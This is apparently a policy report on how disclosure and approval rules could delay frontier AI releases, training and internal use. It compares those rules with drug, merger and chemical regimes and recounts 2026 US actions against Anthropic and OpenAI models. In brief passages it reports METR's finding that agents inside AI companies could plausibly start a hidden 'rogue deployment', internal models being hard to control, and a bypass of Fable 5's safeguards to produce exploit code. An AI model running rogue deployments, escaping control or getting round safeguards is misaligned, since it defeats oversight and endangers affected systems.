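The agencies must persuade a judge to block a merger, because they cannot forbid it themselves when the waiting period ends. If they miss the deadline, they can still challenge the merger, but by then the companies may have combined their staff, closed factories and shared secrets. Congress created the waiting period because courts had found it hard to separate companies that had already merged.

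The Federal Trade Commission introduced a much longer filing form in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. Neither event changed the 30-day waiting period or the power to make a second request.

### Testing a new drug on people

The FDA has to approve a drug before a company can sell it in the United States, but the rule for starting a trial is less strict. The company, university or doctor running the trial files an investigational new drug application, which includes the results of animal studies, details of how the drug is made, the trial plan and the qualifications of the doctors involved. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, also has to expressly approve the trial.

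The FDA objects by ordering a clinical hold, which stops the trial. It can order one if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are not qualified, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. The last ground gives the company a strong reason to file a thorough application.

Once the FDA orders a hold, its silence no longer lets a trial start. The company answers the FDA's objections, and the agency is supposed to reply within 30 days. Even if the reply is late, the hold lasts until the FDA lifts it. The agency can also order a hold in the middle of a trial, for example after an unexpected death.

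Most applications pass without a hold. The FDA researchers Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser examined a year of applications from 2013 and found that the agency had placed about 9% on hold. The rule delayed the other 91% or so by about a month. The FDA can review applications this quickly partly because the first trials of a drug usually involve a few dozen people, so reviewers are judging a small, well-defined experiment. They will also see the results before the drug reaches the public.

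### Making a new chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows a comparison of the two kinds of silence within one regime. A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical in the United States files a premanufacture notice with the EPA at least 90 days before starting. The notice covers the chemical's structure, uses and expected production volume, workers' exposure to it, and any safety tests the company already has. The company generally does not have to run new tests before filing. The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good reason.

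Until 2016, the company could start production when the review period ended, unless the EPA had acted to restrict the chemical. To restrict it, the EPA had to notice a problem and make a legal finding in time, often with very little data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had taken some action to reduce risk for about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted since 1979. The rest could enter production, though in most cases no one had shown they were safe.

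Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA now has to make a finding on every new chemical before the company can start producing it. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can go ahead. If it finds a risk, or lacks the information to decide, it has to impose restrictions, which may include a ban or a requirement for more tests.

The law still sets a 90-day deadline, but the deadline is much weaker than it was. If the EPA misses it, the agency has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days since 2017. Some took more than a year. Companies often agree to pause the review period because they would rather send more data than receive a restriction based on cautious assumptions.

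The new default caused only part of this delay. The 2016 amendment also required the EPA to consider more uses of a chemical, and the agency did not have enough staff for the extra work. But under the old default, an overloaded EPA would have let chemicals into production unexamined. The delay has instead kept out some harmless chemicals along with any dangerous ones, and a delayed chemical may be safer than the older product it would replace.

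### Opening an AI service to the public in China

China requires a filing before many AI services can be released to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators read this broadly enough to cover most chatbots open to the Chinese public.

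In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set out what companies should test. A company samples at least 4,000 items of its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

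These tests cover very different dangers from the ones in SB 53. The list of 31 kinds of risk starts with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and breaches of personal rights. A model that is highly capable of finding flaws in software could still pass.

The company sends the results and supporting documents to its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The provincial office reviews the filing and may test the service, then passes the case to the national office. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, and older rules on algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, however, the regulator treats acceptance of the filing as a condition of opening the service. This is in effect an approval requirement,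 since a company that gets no reply cannot launch.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The system therefore lets many products through, but the counts don't measure how many companies gave up or removed features to pass. An app that connects to a model already on the list can use a quicker local registration.

There is much less evidence on waiting times. The regulator publishes lists of accepted services, but not when the companies applied. Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to expect several months. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, shortly after the rules took effect and on the same day as several competitors. Baidu was still improving the product during those five months, and for most of that time the final rules did not exist. The simultaneous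 launches are therefore better evidence than the five-month gap that companies were waiting for the regulator.

The measures do not cover research and development that a company keeps from the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without the approval it would need to release the model publicly.

### The cause of the delay in each regime

Environmental reviews delay projects because an agency must finish its own review document before it can issue a permit, and because a court may cancel the permit if that document is inadequate. *Seven County* reduced the risk of cancellation but did not remove the requirement to finish the document first.

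The law forbids companies to sell shares in an offering before the registration statement takes effect. They usually wait longer than the 20-day limit, which they waive because they fear a stop order and investors' lawsuits. In a merger, the long delays come from the second request, which keeps the deal on hold until the companies have produced the requested information and another 30 days have passed.

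The FDA can delay a drug trial by ordering a hold, which only the FDA can lift. A new chemical must stay off the market until the EPA makes the finding that Congress has required since 2016, even if the agency misses its deadline. In China, a company cannot open its service until the regulator accepts its filing, and there is no published deadline after which it may open anyway.

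## What a disclosure duty needs before it can delay a model

A disclosure duty delays a model for a fixed time if the developer must file before release and the law prohibits release until a set period after the filing has passed. To block the model altogether, the law also needs a standard that the model can fail and someone with the authority to apply it. The California, New York and Illinois laws and the EU rules contain some of these parts, but none makes a developer wait after filing a report on a model. Where a law imposes a wait, it usually delays the launch by less than the full period, because the developer can finish other work during that time.

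### What happens when one condition is missing

Under a hypothetical statute, a developer must send a full set of test results to a state AI office before releasing a model. The office has trained staff who can run the model themselves. It must refuse any model that would give an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. Release is illegal until the office approves the model or 30 days pass without a refusal.

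The statute meets six conditions:

- a filing that is due before release
- a rule on what counts as a complete filing
- a reviewer with access to the model and enough staff
- a waiting period, or an answer that the developer has to wait for
- a standard that the model can fail
- a bar on release until the wait ends or the answer arrives

Suppose first that the test results were not due until release. The 30 days would have to run from an earlier event, such as the developer's notice that it was training a large model, and could easily end before there were any results to read. The launch would then go ahead on the planned day. The EU code has a mild version of this problem, because the AI Office may receive a company's safety framework only a week before launch, and the results for the model itself on release day or later.

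Without a rule on completeness, a developer could start the 30-day waiting period by filing two pages of general remarks in the week that training ended. It also matters who decides whether a filing is complete. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the deadline for sending an updated Model Report runs from the company's own sign-off. If a waiting period started the same way, the company would control when it began. But if an office could reject filings without a fixed list of required contents, it could call every filing incomplete, and the waiting period would never start. A workable rule probably needs a specific list and a short deadline, perhaps five days, for the office to object that something is missing.

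A list of required contents cannot ensure that a report is any good. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a company that would have to follow them, suggests a harder test for risk reports: readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the risk to someone who had seen everything. This test describes an honest report well, but it would be a poor trigger for a waiting period because two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a report had passed.

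If the office had no reviewers, the waiting period would still delay the launch, but officials would learn nothing from it. The office is more likely to have too few reviewers. Suppose ten companies each release six models or major updates a year, and a proper review takes four people three weeks. The 60 reviews would take 720 person-weeks, which is a year's work for 16 full-time reviewers working 45 weeks each. An office with eight reviewers could finish 30 reviews, and the other 30 models or updates would be released unreviewed when their 30-day waiting periods ended. If the statute instead made developers wait for an answer, the backlog would grow by 30 reviews a year.

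The people who led the drafting of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* thought about staffing in similar terms. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies and called for 100 staff in the European Commission's AI safety unit. They also wanted the Commission to change how it recruits and follow the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying far more than government usually does.

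Reviewers also need a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one. With only the public version, they can learn whether the safeguards hold, but not what the model could do if a user got around them. Signatories of the EU code must give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, but only for models already on the market. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect model weights, hosting infrastructure and source code. Anthropic proposes letting an agency penalize a developer whose independent evaluator had too little time or access.

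The waiting period is the simplest condition to test. Without one, a developer could file and release the model a minute later, as it will be able to do with company registration in New York. A law can also create the wait indirectly by requiring the report "at least 30 days before release", which has the same effect as a 30-day wait as long as releasing the model sooner is illegal.

Without the standard, the office's staff might find that a model gives detailed help with a biological weapon but have no legal ground for refusing it, and the company could release the model when the 30 days ended. The legislature could instead let the office refuse any model it considers too dangerous. Companies would challenge such refusals as arbitrary, and officials could use the power against a company they disliked.

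Anthropic would address this worry by letting the agency act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. One such violation is a finding, by the developer or an independent evaluator, that the company's deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. This would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also leave the most important judgement to the evaluator, whom the company may have chosen. Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

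Finally, if the statute kept everything except the bar, a developer that released its model on the fifth day would owe whatever fine the statute set, but the model would stay available. The wait would then delay only companies that found the fine too expensive or did not want to break the law.

### The minimum for a delay and the minimum for a refusal

A disclosure duty can delay a model for a fixed time if it requires the developer to file before release, sets a waiting period, and bars release until that period ends. A state could pass a law with only these three parts and no reviewers, and it would delay safe and dangerous models alike.

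Such a law could still do some good. If the report were public, researchers and journalists could read it before the launch, and officials could use powers they already have. For example, California's attorney general could seek a court order against a release that broke the developer's own framework, though there would be only a month to do it.

A law that allows a model to be refused needs a standard and a decision-maker, either an agency or a court that hears the agency's case, who can apply it before the waiting period ends. Anthropic describes both options and a compromise for imminent catastrophic risks, in which the agency's order would take effect immediately but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

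If the agency goes to court to delay a model, the waiting period may end before the judge rules. For example, if the wait lasts 30 days and the lawsuit takes four months, the company can release the model before the judgment unless the judge grants a temporary order blocking the release. The legislature could prevent this by creating a fast track for these cases or by extending the wait automatically when the agency sues.

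### How long the delay lasts

Four quantities determine the delay:

- *T* is the day on which the developer would have released the model anyway.
- *F* is the day on which the filing is complete.
- *W* is the length of the wait in days.
- *S* is the number of days for which the clock stops, for example while the office waits for missing results.

The wait ends on day *F* + *W* + *S*, so:

**added delay = max(0, *F* + *W* + *S* − *T*)**

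The "max" is there because a wait that ends before the developer is ready costs it nothing.

In a hypothetical launch, a developer begins its final tests on day 0, finishes them on day 50 and plans to release the model on day 60. It uses the ten days in between to prepare servers, prices and publicity. The developer files its report as soon as the tests are done, except where the report is due at release.

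| Rule | *F* | *W* | *S* | Earliest release | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report due at release | 60 | 0 | 0 | Day 60 | None |
| 30-day wait, filing 10 days early | 50 | 30 | 0 | Day 80 | 20 days |
| 90-day wait with a 30-day stoppage | 50 | 90 | 30 | Day 170 | 110 days |
| Approval with no deadline | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | Day of approval | No upper limit |

Under an approval requirement, the delay depends on when the agency answers. If it answers on day 58, the launch does not slip, but if it answers on day 240, the launch slips by 180 days. Approval by a quick agency can therefore delay a launch less than a 30-day wait would.

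Each day earlier that the developer files shortens the delay by a day, until there is no delay. If it files on day 30, while tests are still running, the 30-day wait ends on day 60 and the launch goes ahead on time. The office still has a month to read the results, so a waiting period can be useful without delaying the launch. Longer waits are much harder to offset by filing early. To avoid any delay from the 90-day wait and the 30-day stoppage, the developer would have to file on day −60, two months before its final tests began.

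The length of the delay therefore depends on how complete a filing must be. If it must contain final results for the version that the company will release, the developer cannot file before day 50, and a 30-day wait adds at least 20 days. If preliminary results are enough, the delay may disappear, but the office spends the month reading about a model slightly different from the one people will use. The law could instead have the developer file its main results on day 30, with a 30-day wait, and its final results on day 50, with a 10-day wait, so that both waits end on day 60.

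A waiting period would also need to specify which releases it covers. Companies update their models often, and a 30-day wait for every update would delay repairs to faulty safeguards. Anthropic would require a new system card only when a company releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model had. The same test would suit a waiting period because it would let most repairs through, but someone would have to check a company's claim that an update was minor.

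The formula is simpler than a real launch, mainly because outsiders cannot observe *T*. A company that knows about a 30-day wait will plan around it and may announce a date that already includes it, which would make the launch appear to be on time. A company might also blame regulators for delaying a model that was not ready. *T* can also change during the wait. If a rival's launch would have made the developer release its model on day 55, the 30-day wait delays the release by 25 days instead of 20.

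### When the only sanction is a fine

Where the law does not bar release, a developer that weighs only money will wait if the expected penalty is larger than the value of releasing now. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose the developer in the example faces the 30-day wait, which would delay its launch by 20 days. Each day of delay would permanently cost it $5 million in profit because some customers would sign up with a rival. Releasing on day 60 instead of waiting is therefore worth $100 million. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the attorney general will sue and win. All these figures are invented, but the maximum fines below are real.

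| Maximum fine | Expected fine | 20-day delay, costing $100 million | 110-day delay, costing $550 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $500,000 | Releases early | Releases early |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | $1.5 million | Releases early | Releases early |
| 3% of an annual turnover of $20 billion (EU) | $300 million | Waits | Releases early |

California's maximum fine would have to be more than 200 times as large to persuade the developer to accept the 20-day delay. A fine on the EU's scale would be enough for that delay, but at $5 million a day it would not be enough for a delay longer than 60 days. The table also favors the regulators, because it uses the maximum fine in every case and leaves out the years that may pass before the company pays.

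A penalty that grows every day will make the developer wait, however long the delay, if the expected penalty for each day is more than the $5 million the developer gains that day by not waiting. If the chance of paying is 50%, the fine must be more than $10 million a day. New York and Illinois will charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

An agency could also, as Anthropic suggests, forbid a developer to deploy further models until it corrects its violations. If the next launch is 90 days away and the correction takes 30 days, the ban costs the developer nothing. If the correction requires a new independent evaluation that takes 120 days, the launch slips by 30 days. At the same $5 million a day, that delay costs the developer $150 million, or 150 times California's maximum fine.

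These sums leave out other reasons to comply. A company that openly broke a safety law could lose customers, staff and government contracts, and if the model then hurt people, the breach would count against it in court. A second violation might bring a heavier penalty, as it can in New York and Illinois, and would probably make regulators less patient with the company's later models. A judge might order the company to withdraw the model, which would wipe out much of the gain from releasing it early. Large companies also tend to obey a clear prohibition even when the fine is small, because their lawyers and directors do not want to approve an obvious breach. A clear prohibition may therefore delay a launch even with a weak penalty, but a vague duty with the same penalty probably would not, because the company could persuade itself that it had complied.

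### What it would take to amend the existing rules

One new sentence in California's law would supply all three parts of a fixed delay: "A large frontier developer shall not deploy a new frontier model until 30 days after publishing its transparency report." *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists the breaches that carry a penalty, and the amendment should add early release to that list. Otherwise the state would have to rely on its general law against unlawful business practices to enforce the delay. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a company that had promised the government a model by a certain date might not have to wait.

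New York's registration rule already includes a prohibition that could delay a model. The text from the New York State Legislature requires a developer to renew its disclosure statement after any material change. If the state's AI office required every statement to list the developer's models with their latest test results, a new model would arguably be such a change. The developer would then have to file its results before releasing the model, without any new legislation.

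That still would not create a waiting period. A court might well doubt that the office could add one by regulation, because the legislature gave it rulemaking power to promote safety and transparency and did not mention delaying releases. It would be safer for the legislature to amend the law so that a statement covering a new model takes effect 30 days after filing. The amendment should apply only to deployment, unless the legislature also wants to delay training and internal use. The Illinois General Assembly's clause is nearly identical, so the same amendment would work in Illinois.

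The EU could start by changing the code to ask signatories to send the Model Report and then wait 30 days before release. The drafters recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases, and a regular review would be an obvious occasion for this change. But companies could decline to sign the new version, so binding all of them to a delay would require amending the AI Act. The EU would then be closer than the three states to being able to refuse a model, because the Commission can already test and restrict models.

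In the table, "partly" means that a rule contains something useful for the condition but would not meet it alone.

| Condition | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing due before release | No; the report may appear at release | Only the company's registration | Only the company's registration | Partly; the framework, but not the Model Report |
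| Rule on completeness | Partly; a list of contents | Partly; a list of contents | Partly; a list of contents | Partly; a detailed list for signatories |
| Reviewer with access and staff | No | Partly; an office, but no right to test models | Partly; a yearly auditor of compliance | Partly; a right to test models, but a small staff |
| Wait or required answer | No | No | No | No |
| Standard the model can fail | Partly; the developer's own framework | Partly; the developer's own framework | Partly; the developer's own framework, from 2028 | Partly; the company's own criteria and a general duty to reduce risk |
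| Bar on release until the condition is met | No | Only for unregistered companies | Only for unregistered companies | No; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later |
| Smallest amendment that would cause a delay | No deployment until 30 days after the report | A statement for each new model, effective after 30 days | A statement for each new model, effective after 30 days | No release until 30 days after the Model Report, written into the Act |

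## Controls on training, internal use and release

A rule that delays a model's release does not stop the developer from using the model internally or training the next one. To slow those activities, a law must set requirements that developers have to meet before internal use or training. By late 2026, the public could not use the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies relied on AI for much of their own research.

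A control that blocks an early stage also blocks any later stage that depends on it. For example, a developer that may not start a training run cannot use or release the model the run would have produced. A control on release does not itself restrict training or internal use before release.

| | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Report planned training runs above a set size | Report what the model does inside the company and what risks it poses | Publish test results by the day of release |
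| Gate | No run above that size until a wait ends or an agency agrees | No use beyond testing until a wait ends or an agency agrees | No outside access until a wait ends or an agency agrees |
| Trigger | The amount of computing the developer plans to use | The first real work, or access to the company's training code | The first outside user |
| How a regulator would find out | The developer's notice, or records of large computing clusters | The developer's reports, whistleblowers or invited evaluators | The launch itself, unless only a few partners get access |

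### Training

The US government came close to adopting a permanent disclosure rule for training. In an executive order of October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent those companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed the permanent rule that September in the Federal Register (2024).

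Under the proposal, a company had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It also had to report very large computing clusters. The bureau would then send questions about the security of the run, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The company had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The bureau thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

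The proposal gave the bureau no way to postpone a training run. A company could send its notice on July 15, start training that afternoon and answer the bureau's questions while the run continued. The bureau cited as its authority a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president gather information about industries supporting national defense, so a power to delay training would probably have needed another legal basis.

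The notice could also have come after training began. If a company decided on a run in late April and started it in May, its first notice would not have been due until July 15. A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical top speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed, so a whole run could fit between two filing dates. But companies usually plan their largest runs well ahead, so the six-month window would probably have covered most of them.

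The bureau does not appear to have made the rule final before President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Adding one sentence to the proposal would have turned it into a gate, for example by banning a company from starting a training run until 30 days after it had answered the bureau's questions. Officials would have had little to judge, because nobody can test a model before it exists. They could have reviewed the company's security and the test results for its previous model, or required a second check partway through training. A gate at this stage has the advantage that a company would have trouble hiding a large run, since the bureau could compare the company's notices with the reports on computing clusters.

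Companies sometimes delay training voluntarily. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, to allow for more security.

### Internal use

The state laws require only periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. A gate on internal use would bar a company from using a new model for anything except testing until a waiting period ended or an agency approved wider use.

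A trigger for a gate on internal use is harder to write than one for a gate on release, because internal use grows gradually, from a few researchers trying out a model to large numbers of agents writing code. Anthropic told Axios that it also trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A gate on every version would stop ordinary research. A law could instead apply the gate once a model can change the company's training code, or once it works unsupervised for more than a set number of hours, but an outsider could not observe either event.

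A regulator would therefore depend on the company, its employees or evaluators the company lets in. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes unusually good access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing.

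This kind of access has limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let a METR team examine internal data and interview staff, but then redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the law had made that threshold a condition of internal use, whether Anthropic was allowed to keep using the models could have depended on who applied the threshold.

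### The gap between internal and public models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios, the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and the company used both "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests. The gap in ability between the two models was modest, about 1.5 points on Anthropic's own index, with wide error bars.

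By November the gap was much larger, according to Mills, whose sources said internal models were difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous accounts, but some is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which controls on release would not have prevented.

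These internal models affect the pace of development because the companies use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

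In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much Mythos Preview helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic had this gain weeks before any outside partner did. By September, it was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

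OpenAI's figures are more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

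METR's assessment is the best outside check on these numbers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it still rated the model well below its human researchers and engineers. AI is probably speeding up the research, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

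### How a 60-day release delay affects the next model

In an invented example, a developer starts using model A internally on day 0 and plans to release it on day 60. Meanwhile its researchers prepare to train model B. The preparations take 90 days with A's help, or 150 days with the company's older model.

| Situation | A's release | Start of B's training |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Day 60 | Day 90 |
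| Release gate that adds 60 days | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| The same gate, where B also needs 30 days of revenue or user data from A | Day 120 | Day 150 |
| The same gate, with a ban on using A to build B until day 120 | Day 120 | Day 138 |

The release gate alone does not delay the development of B, because the researchers had access to A from day 0. If every model faces the same 60-day delay, each reaches the public 60 days late, but the interval between releases stays the same.

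The gate delays B if training B requires something that only releasing A can provide. Suppose the computing for B costs $2.5 billion, the company has $1 billion available, and A would bring in an extra $50 million a day. Without the gate, 30 days of sales raise the remaining $1.5 billion by day 90. With the gate, the company doesn't have the money until day 150. If it can borrow the $1.5 billion, B starts on day 90 even with the gate.

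A law that controls internal use also delays B. Under the ban in the last row, the researchers work with the older model for 120 days and finish 80% of the preparations. They complete the remaining 20% with A in 18 days, so B starts 48 days late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

A release gate could even make B arrive sooner. If the company had set aside computing power to serve A to customers, its researchers could use it for experiments during the 60 days.

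### Whether a release gate would keep models inside or slow them down

Release gates could give companies another reason to keep their best models to themselves, where fewer people can examine them. A company can make money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. Selling access to such a product might well count as deployment under the state laws, but selling only the results, such as the design of a new drug, probably would not.

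Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company without running all the tests it runs before deployment, which is the best evidence that internal models can get less scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

But Model 2 does not show that requiring approval before release would cause companies to keep more models internal. Anthropic described it as one of the exploratory versions it trains in normal research, and neither the state laws nor the EU code required permission to release it. Companies already have other reasons to hold models back, and nobody appears to have measured how much an approval requirement adds to them. China requires approval, but its lists of accepted services do not show which models companies kept internal. Whatever the size of the effect, a law could reduce the risk by requiring the same tests before wide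 internal use as before release, so that companies could not avoid the tests by keeping a model internal.

The opposite argument is that a release gate would slow development, because sales pay for computing and users reveal what needs fixing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. It notes that more revenue means more money for computing. But these figures do not show what a two-month delay would cost. The company would keep selling its older models during the wait, and investors might cover the lost revenue, though they might also invest less in a company whose best model was held up by a regulator. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI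 and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the release of Astra. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development, so the episode is not a clean test of the effect of a later release alone.

There is less evidence on user feedback, and some of it suggests that companies can get what they need for AI research from their own staff. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had several models suggest the next step. Its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Anthropic could measure this progress without outside users, but it could not learn in the same way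 what millions of them would try, including new ways around the safeguards. A release delay may therefore slow what a company learns about misuse more than it slows the company's research.

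## How the US government held back models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the general public for almost two. Anthropic withdrew its model because of an export-control order, and OpenAI held its model back because officials asked it to. The government did not use a disclosure law in either case. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models, but it has kept the text secret.

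| Measure | Dates | May the developer release if the government stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on frontier models | Signed June 2 | Yes |
| Export licence for Fable 5 | June 12 to June 30 | No, if any foreign national could use it |
| Export licence for Mythos 5 | June 12 to June 30, with some US organizations exempt from June 26 | No, if any foreign national could use it |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | Yes in law, but OpenAI waited |
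| Voluntary testing framework | Finished by August 3 | Yes in law |

### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

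The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not be covered. Under the order, the government asks developers for the model itself, whereas the state laws call for documents about it. Officials can therefore run the model and do not have to rely on the developer's summary of its tests.

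The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as coming before public release. If a company gave partners a model on September 1 and the public on October 1, the government could have it from early August. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

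The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that Trump could not have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The order is not a gate under the one-question test, because a developer may ignore the framework, or join it and release the model before the 30 days are up.

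### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

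The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that officials had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

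Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The export order was a gating duty, because Anthropic could not give foreign nationals access until Commerce agreed, however long that took. The order legally allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but Anthropic could not identify them, so they lost access too. The order also worked as a stop power, because Fable 5 had already been public for three days. It also restricted internal use, which no state law does, by barring some of Anthropic's staff from the models.

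Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reported. The letter exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce removed the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

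In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The government therefore kept some influence over Anthropic's releases after the licence requirement ended.

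Anthropic also promised designated officials more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. It trained a new classifier, an automated system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

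It is hard to tell whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts its findings.

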